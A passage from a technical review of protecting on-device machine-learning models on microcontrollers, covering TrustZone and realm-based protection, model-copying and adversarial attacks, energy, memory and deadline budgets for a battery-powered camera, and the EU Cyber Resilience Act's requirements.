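The test board's Cortex-M33 processor runs at 110 MHz. The values in the energy column are based on a power draw of 20.2 mW, which is implied by Zhang and Sadredini's figures for a closely related chip at the same speed.

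| Operation | Time | Energy | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising a user | 457 ms | 9.2 mJ | For each new user or limit |
| Creating the environment | 77 ms | 1.5 mJ | Once per session |
| Inference without the third environment | 1,160.93 ms | 23.5 mJ | – |
| Inference in the third environment | 1,161.76 ms | 23.5 mJ | Every inference |
| Signing the proof | 230 ms | 4.7 mJ | Every proof |

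VECODI's reported overhead of 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, is the difference between the two inference times. It excludes signing the proof, which adds another 20%. Kiri and colleagues leave signing out because a design that ran the model in the Secure World would also have to sign its results. That is fair when comparing those two designs, but a device that sends results over a secure channel that is already open needs only an authentication tag, which takes microseconds.

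Checking the user's request probably takes even longer. Authorising a user involves little more than checking one signature, yet takes 457 ms. Every inference request is also signed, so the Secure World must do similar work each time. The 0.83 ms can't include that work, presumably because the version used for comparison also checks a signature. If so, the model itself needs only about 700 ms, and checking the request's signature and signing the result roughly doubles that.

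Two changes would reduce this overhead. A single request and proof could cover ten images, provided the counter rose by ten, which would cut the signing time to 23 ms per image. The device could also replace signatures with authentication codes based on a shared key, which are far faster to compute. However, anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so the vendor might have to check all results for its customers.

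While interrupts are off, which lasts more than a second, the device can't respond to a button, a timer or an incoming radio packet. This could rule the design out for a heart monitor. Kiri and colleagues suggest adopting an existing method that allows interrupts during a proof, but they haven't built it into VECODI.

VECODI also reduces the amount of trusted code. It adds 1,523 lines to the Secure World, 95.6% fewer than the 34,865 needed if the inference code ran there. That count excludes the general-purpose secure firmware beneath VECODI's own functions, so the Secure World as a whole shrinks by a smaller percentage. A bug in the inference code could still leak the model or falsify a result, because that code handles the secret weights and produces the answer that the Secure World signs. VECODI's main benefit is that such a bug no longer endangers the device's keys.

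Kiri and colleagues also tested a split that the earlier research had already broken. They protected only the last three layers, about half of the model, and left the rest readable in flash. VECODI doesn't require a split, and this model is small enough to protect whole. The time to create the environment grew in proportion to the size of the protected part, so protecting all 76 KB should take about 140 ms instead of 77 ms. The decrypted weights would take up 40% of the 192 KB of normal RAM. A larger model, such as Yadav's 627 KB scene classifier, would still need a split on this class of chip.

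### Larger devices can protect the whole model

Arm has designed a processor extension for phones and Linux boards that adds realms, virtual machines whose memory the main operating system can't read. Unlike TrustZone's secure memory, a realm can be gigabytes in size. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues ran eight complete models in realms, including a chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters (*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, 2025).

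The design combines attestation with a secure channel. The realm opens a TLS connection to the vendor and sends a signed report on its software, and the vendor sends the model only after checking the report. The report should also identify that connection's key; otherwise, malware could pass off a genuine realm's report as its own. The vendor can also build the realm's software to limit the number of inferences.

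Inference took 17 to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues counted instructions on a simulator because no compatible hardware was available, and they caution that the overhead on a real chip may differ.

Boards with only TrustZone can also sometimes avoid splitting the model. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) fitted whole vision models into TrustZone on an Nvidia Jetson board. They replaced each large matrix of weights with the product of two smaller ones and used processor instructions that handle four numbers at once. In some configurations, inference in the TEE was as fast as on the board's graphics processor.

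### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker can learn from a model's answers even if the model itself is perfectly hidden. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on image classifiers with 8-bit weights, the usual kind on microcontrollers. They gave the device tens of thousands of images, recorded its labels and trained a larger model to give the same ones. The copy agreed with the original on 79 to 84% of images. Collecting the answers took half an hour to three and a half hours, depending on the board.

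They then made adversarial examples for the copy and tried them on the original. Working from the copy helps because an 8-bit model's output changes in small jumps, which makes it hard to calculate how to alter an image. The copy doesn't round its numbers, so the calculation works. Accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 85.3% to 38.0%, but a person detector's accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues think the detector was more robust because a model with two classes has a single boundary, and an image has to change more to cross it.

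A query limit low enough to stop the copying would be impractical for most products. A device that runs one inference a minute makes 10,000 in a week, and a camera that runs ten a second makes 36,000 in an hour. A lifetime limit of a few thousand would disable the first within days and the second within minutes. TEESlice assumes an even lower limit, only a few hundred queries for tens of thousands of training images, which the slower device would use up in less than a day. A lifetime limit suits only products that people use rarely, such as a door lock that checks 20 faces a day, or 7,300 a year.

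Most products would need an allowance that the vendor renews. If a device that needs 1,440 inferences a day gets 1,500, collecting enough answers takes weeks instead of hours. An attacker can shorten this by buying several devices and pooling their answers. VECODI's authorisation token identifies the program and the model but not the device, so one token might work on all the attacker's devices. A vendor can prevent that by encrypting the model with a different key for each device, which changes the identifier in the token.

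Kiri and colleagues let the vendor choose the query limit, but the vendor has little evidence to base it on. Huckelberry and colleagues tested only one number of queries, so their results don't show how quickly the copy gets worse with fewer queries.

The attack might not need the device's answers. The images came from the same public collections used to train the original models, and those collections include correct labels, so an attacker could train a substitute on them without querying the device. The study doesn't test how well adversarial examples from such a substitute would work. If they worked nearly as well, a query limit would do little to prevent the attack.

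Query limits should be more useful when the model was trained on private data, because the device's answers may then be the attacker's only source of labels. They should also stop attacks that need thousands of queries for each altered image. In earlier tests cited by Huckelberry and colleagues, two such attacks cut accuracy on the ten-class task to 13% or less.

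## Fitting the defences into one energy, memory and time budget

A product has to run all its defences from one battery, in one memory and before one deadline. Suppose that a camera runs on two AA cells, classifies one picture a minute and has to last a year. An alkaline AA cell stores about 2.5 amp-hours at 1.5 V, so the camera's energy budget is

2 × 2.5 Ah × 1.5 V × 3,600 s/h = 27,000 J

27,000 J / 365 = 74 J a day

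74 J / 86,400 s = 0.86 mW on average

The usable amount is somewhat lower, because cells lose charge as they age and the voltage converter wastes some energy.

### What the main task leaves over

Several 2026 studies measured what a small model uses per result. Yadav tested the main scene classifier and a smaller one on both an ESP32-S3 and an RP2040, the chip in the Pico W. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) measured an 8-bit network on a GD32F4. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) used a Portenta H7 board, and *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) ran an activity-recognition model (walking, sitting and similar activities) on an MSP430 chip with 512 bytes of RAM.

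| Task and chip | Energy per result | Energy per day at one result a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bird calls, Portenta H7 | 4.1–7.6 mJ | 6–11 J |
| 8-bit network, GD32F4 | 5.8 mJ | 8.4 J |
| Small scene classifier, ESP32-S3 | 14.6 mJ | 21 J |
| Physical activity, MSP430 | 31–46 mJ | 45–66 J |
| Main scene classifier, ESP32-S3 | 38.6 mJ | 56 J |
| Small scene classifier, RP2040 | 101 mJ | 146 J |

The bird-call figure includes turning sound into model input, which takes 32 ms, compared with 21 ms for the inference itself. The other figures leave out input preparation, so a finished product would use more than they show.

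Sensing can also use far more energy than the model. *SilentWear* (2026) describes a wearable that recognises silent speech from muscle signals. Its model uses 0.64 mW, which would fit the camera's budget, but measuring the signals uses 15.3 mW and the whole device uses 20.5 mW. Two AA cells would run it for about 15 days.

With the main scene classifier on an ESP32-S3, the camera has about 18 J a day left, some of which it uses while asleep. The MSP430 drew less than 25 µA asleep, the smallest current its meter could resolve, so it used at most 87 µW, or 7.5 J a day. If the camera uses no more than that asleep, at least 11 J a day remains for communication and security.

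### Adding the defences

The next table adds defences to the camera. The handshake figure is for ML-KEM-512 with ML-DSA-44 on the Pico 2 W, where Gillot and colleagues completed 204.7 handshakes per joule above idle. The traffic detector is SecCAN, which Khandelwal and Shreejith measured at 73.7 µJ per message. The power-trace check is AdvScan's, which uses an estimated 0.18 mJ.

| Item | Energy each time | How often | Energy per day |
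|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a picture | 38.6 mJ | Every minute | 55.6 J |
| Sleeping | – | Between pictures | Up to 7.5 J |
| Encrypting and sending a 20-byte result | 24–165 µJ | Every minute | 0.03–0.24 J |
| Post-quantum handshake | 4.9 mJ | Every hour | 0.12 J |
| Checking the power trace | 0.18 mJ | Every picture | 0.26 J |
| Checking traffic | 73.7 µJ | Every second | 6.4 J |
| Total | | | About 70 J |

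This total fits the budget with about 4 J to spare. Signing a proof of execution for every result, as VECODI does, would add 4.7 mJ a minute, or 6.8 J a day, and exceed the budget. Opening a new connection every minute instead of every hour would also exceed it, because handshakes would then use 7.0 J a day. The camera's energy budget therefore has room for only one of traffic checks every second, a signed proof for every picture, or a handshake every minute.

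A poor choice of algorithms can use up the whole budget. The least efficient combination on the ESP32, a hybrid key exchange with an Ed25519 signature, used 87 mJ per handshake (11.5 handshakes per joule). Handshakes would therefore use 2.1 J a day if the camera connects every hour, but 125 J if it connects every minute.

### What the total leaves out

These figures come from different boards, so the total is only a rough guide. SecCAN is also a poor model for a sensor because it was built for cars. Li and colleagues designed a detector for a LoRa sensor node. At one packet a second, it would use about 0.35 J a day if built into the processor core, or 17 J if run as software. Khandelwal and Shreejith ran two published software detectors on Raspberry Pi boards, and the detectors used 0.39 and 1.29 mJ per message. At one message a second, that would be 34 and 111 J a day.

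The largest omissions are idle power and the radio. The handshake figure covers only energy above idle. Yadav's RP2040 board drew about 75 mW while waiting with its clocks running. If the Pico 2 W draws the same, a 93 ms handshake uses another 7 mJ, for a total of 12 mJ, and one handshake a minute uses 17 J a day instead of 7 J. The worst ESP32 handshake takes 1.7 seconds. Adding the 146 mW that an ESP32-S3 draws while idle would bring its total to about 340 mJ, or nearly 500 J a day at one a minute.

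These figures exclude joining the Wi-Fi network. A radio also has to be on to receive a message every second, so the 6.4 J for checking those messages may be the smallest part of the energy used to handle them. In the Bluetooth mesh that Sorescu and colleagues tested, two AA cells would run a board for less than a week, even with a report only every ten seconds.

Zales, Sharma and Srivastava (2026) show in *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* that the energy of one operation can be very misleading. They ran a motion-tracking model on an STM32 development board every half second and measured the energy used over the whole interval. Inference used 8 mJ of the 405 mJ total. At that rate, the board drew about 0.8 W and would empty the camera's cells in nine hours.

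The energy used while waiting also cancelled most of the saving from a faster clock. The model used 8.0 mJ in 6.7 ms at 800 MHz, and 17.1 mJ in 17.7 ms at 300 MHz. The faster setting then waited 11 ms longer, which used an estimated 8.8 mJ, or 97% of the saving. Over the full half-second interval, however, the slower clock used 0.4% less energy.

The measurements include the power drawn by a debugging chip that a product would not have, and Zales and colleagues point out that finishing early saves more energy when the board draws little power asleep. A designer who moves the camera's software from a development board to a product therefore needs to measure its energy use again.

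### Costs that an attacker can increase

The chip uses energy each time it classifies a picture, opens a connection or checks a message, and it also draws idle power for as long as it is awake. The camera's owner chooses how many pictures to classify, but an attacker can keep the chip awake by sending more messages and opening more connections.

At 100 messages a second, SecCAN would use 637 J a day and the cells would last about 38 days. If the flood also kept an ESP32-S3 awake, idling alone would use 12,600 J a day, and the cells would last two days. As with forced handshakes, the camera has to limit how long it stays awake.

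Software can also keep a chip awake by mistake. The activity model on the MSP430 takes 13 ms to process each sensor reading, and a new reading arrives every 20 ms, so the chip should sleep about a third of the time. Yet it drew 5.14 mA on this schedule and 5.10 mA when computing without a break, so it apparently never slept. *From Compression to Deployment* gives a battery life of 602 hours, but the measured current implies about 414.

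### Memory

The main scene classifier and AdvScan's power trace leave about 55 KB of the ESP32-S3's largest memory block for the connection. The keys and signatures of a post-quantum handshake take up nearly 8 KB of that, and the encryption library and network software need working memory too. Gillot and colleagues did not record how much memory was free during their handshakes, so a designer has to test whether everything fits.

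A software update can change whether the defences fit. When Yadav installed newer versions of the inference software, energy per inference fell by 7.5%, but the model's working memory grew to 245 KB. With the power trace also in memory, only about 35 KB would be left.

On an RP2040, the same classifier and its software take up 224,144 of 262,144 bytes. The power trace would leave 28,000 bytes for everything else. Fortunately, the camera does not need all this memory at once, because it can free the model's working memory before it connects:

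peak memory = permanent data + the larger of (model + trace) and (network + handshake)

The network software could reuse about 209 KB of the classifier's memory that serves as working space, which would make almost all of the chip's memory available for the handshake. This camera would still exceed its energy budget, because the main classifier uses 163 mJ per picture on the RP2040, or 235 J a day.

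Sharing memory is a security risk because the network software might read or send whatever the model left behind. The camera should therefore erase the working memory before the network software uses it. A reset can interrupt the erasing, and Kiri and colleagues point out that decrypted weights may then remain in ordinary RAM. They suggest clearing that memory at every start.

### Meeting a deadline

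Suppose that the camera has to send an alarm within 500 ms of taking a picture. These times come from several chips:

- Classifying the picture: 153 ms
- Checking the power trace: about 2 ms
- Signing the result: 230 ms
- Opening a connection: 93 ms

The total is 478 ms, and the remaining 22 ms is unlikely to be enough for taking the picture, waking the radio and joining the network. If the camera already has an open connection, the total falls to 385 ms. If it also protects the result with an authentication tag instead of a signature, the total falls to about 155 ms, but the server no longer has proof of which program produced the result.

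The handshake time is a median, so half of all handshakes take longer. A designer who needs to meet the deadline nearly every time should use a high percentile instead.

Checking the power trace on a separate chip over the slowest link would alone take longer than the deadline allows. Paul and Zuzak suggest releasing the answer before the check finishes, but a manipulated answer can then take effect before the warning arrives. The server can correct an alarm message later, but if the answer controls a door lock, the door may already be open.

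Some devices have enough time for a defence but not enough memory. The activity model on the MSP430 finishes in time for every reading, with about 7 ms to spare, so a 2 ms check would fit its schedule. But a 10 KB trace is about twenty times the size of the chip's RAM.

### Running the detector less often

If a detector runs for w seconds out of every T seconds, it has a chance of roughly

(w + L) / T, up to a maximum of 1

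of being on at some point during an attack that lasts L seconds. Running a 1 mW detector for only one second in every 20 cuts its energy use from 86 to 4.3 J a day. The detector would still notice a flood that lasts 20 seconds. It would have only a 5.5% chance of being on during an attack that takes a tenth of a second, and an attacker who knows the schedule could avoid it altogether.

Switching off a detector does not reduce security while there is nothing to attack. For example, a glitch detector can sleep while the clock is stopped, and a traffic detector can sleep while the radio is off. The camera should switch detectors off during these periods before it switches any off while an attack is possible.

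Another way to save energy is to run a cheap detector continuously and have it wake an expensive one. Vijay, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ZoionNET*, built a sensor of this kind that listens for elephants, monkeys and big cats near villages in southern India. A small model decides ten times a second whether it hears one of these animals. To avoid waking the larger model for every false alarm, the sensor smooths the small model's output:

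sₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) sₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the newest output, sₜ is the smoothed value, and α sets how much the newest output counts. When sₜ crosses a threshold, the larger model starts and identifies the animal. Vijay and colleagues say they have not measured how much energy this saves.

The same arrangement could detect attacks. Suppose a simple rule uses 1 µJ per message and passes 1% of messages to SecCAN. At 100 messages a second, the two together use 15 J a day, compared with 637 J if SecCAN checks every message. They catch only attacks that both stages flag. If the rule passes 90% of attacks to SecCAN and SecCAN flags 99% of those, the overall recall is 89%.

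Smoothing makes short attacks harder to catch. With α = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and a smoothed score that starts at zero, the first stage has to give its highest output seven times in a row before the second stage wakes. An elephant is usually audible for that long, but a single malicious packet is over too soon. A designer should therefore use smoothing to detect floods but send a malformed packet straight to the second stage. An attacker can also keep the second stage awake by sending suspicious-looking messages, so its running time needs a limit.

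### Moving the detector or changing the chip

A gateway is a device, usually plugged into the mains, that relays messages between sensors and the internet. Running the traffic detector on the gateway saves the camera 6.4 J a day and allows a much larger detector. But the gateway cannot detect radio messages that an attacker sends directly to the camera, or faults inside the chip. If the camera encrypts its messages all the way to the server, the gateway also cannot inspect their contents. Letting it decrypt them would improve detection, but the owner would then have to trust the gateway.

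Moving a detector from the camera to the gateway isn't worthwhile if sending the data it needs takes more energy than running it on the camera. The gateway can inspect traffic without extra data from the camera because it already relays that traffic. To check a power trace, however, it would need another 10 KB for every picture, which would take 11 to 76 J a day to send. The camera can do the same check itself using 0.26 J.

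A dedicated circuit keeps detection on the device. At one packet a second, the separate circuit in the LoRa node would use up to 0.19 mW less than software. However, the circuit is harder to update than software, so it may miss new attacks that updated software would recognise.

A larger microcontroller can solve the memory problem without using more energy, as the handshakes on the Pico 2 W show. The small scene classifier uses one-seventh as much energy on the ESP32-S3 as on the RP2040.

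Adding external memory is a worse solution for this camera. When Yadav moved the small classifier's working data to an external chip, the data became exposed to probing and energy per picture rose from 14.6 to 22.4 mJ, which adds 11 J a day. A Linux board is not feasible, because a Raspberry Pi idling at 2.5 W would empty the cells in three hours. Its operating system would also enlarge the trusted computing base.

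Using a smaller model may save the most energy. Replacing the main scene classifier with the small one frees 35 J a day, enough for traffic checks every second, a signed proof for every picture and a handshake every minute. But accuracy falls from 89.5% to 76.5%, which more than doubles the error rate.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most products that connect to a device or network, and it does not exempt those with small batteries or cheap chips. A manufacturer that sells in the EU therefore may not leave out a defence simply because it needs more energy than the battery can supply. The Act excludes products that certain other EU laws cover, including medical devices and motor vehicles, so many heart monitors and car controllers have to meet different rules.

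Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A product placed on the market before then has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

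Annex I lists the requirements. The right-hand column estimates what some of them would mean for the camera.

| Requirement | Effect on the camera |
|---|---|
| Keep stored and transmitted data confidential, for example with state-of-the-art encryption | Under 0.4 J a day for encrypted results and hourly handshakes |
| Protect data, commands, programs and settings from unauthorised changes, and report corruption | About 0.02 J to hash the model once a day |
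| Allow vulnerabilities to be fixed through security updates, automatically where applicable | 0.5–3.3 J to receive a 627 KB model |
| Keep essential functions available, including during denial-of-service attacks | Limits on connections and time awake |
| Record and monitor relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for the user | Storage for a log, and energy to send it |

Most of these defences use little energy, apart from the radio's overhead. Updates may be harder to fit in memory, as with the newer inference software. The manufacturer has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, so the camera needs spare memory for future updates.

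Manufacturers apply the Act's requirements on the basis of a risk assessment and must explain in the technical documentation why any requirement does not apply. The Act does not specify an encryption algorithm or explicitly require post-quantum cryptography, a machine-learning detector or tamper sensors. But the state of the art will change, and a camera that cannot run newer algorithms may fall behind it.

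Who assesses a product depends on its intended use. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. Home security cameras are listed as important products, which need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards or an EU certification scheme. Stand-alone intrusion detection systems and tamper-resistant microcontrollers are in a stricter class, but building one into a camera does not by itself move the camera into that class. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

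The manufacturer remains responsible for work moved off the device. If the camera depends on the manufacturer's own server for one of its functions, then under the Act the server's software counts as part of the product.
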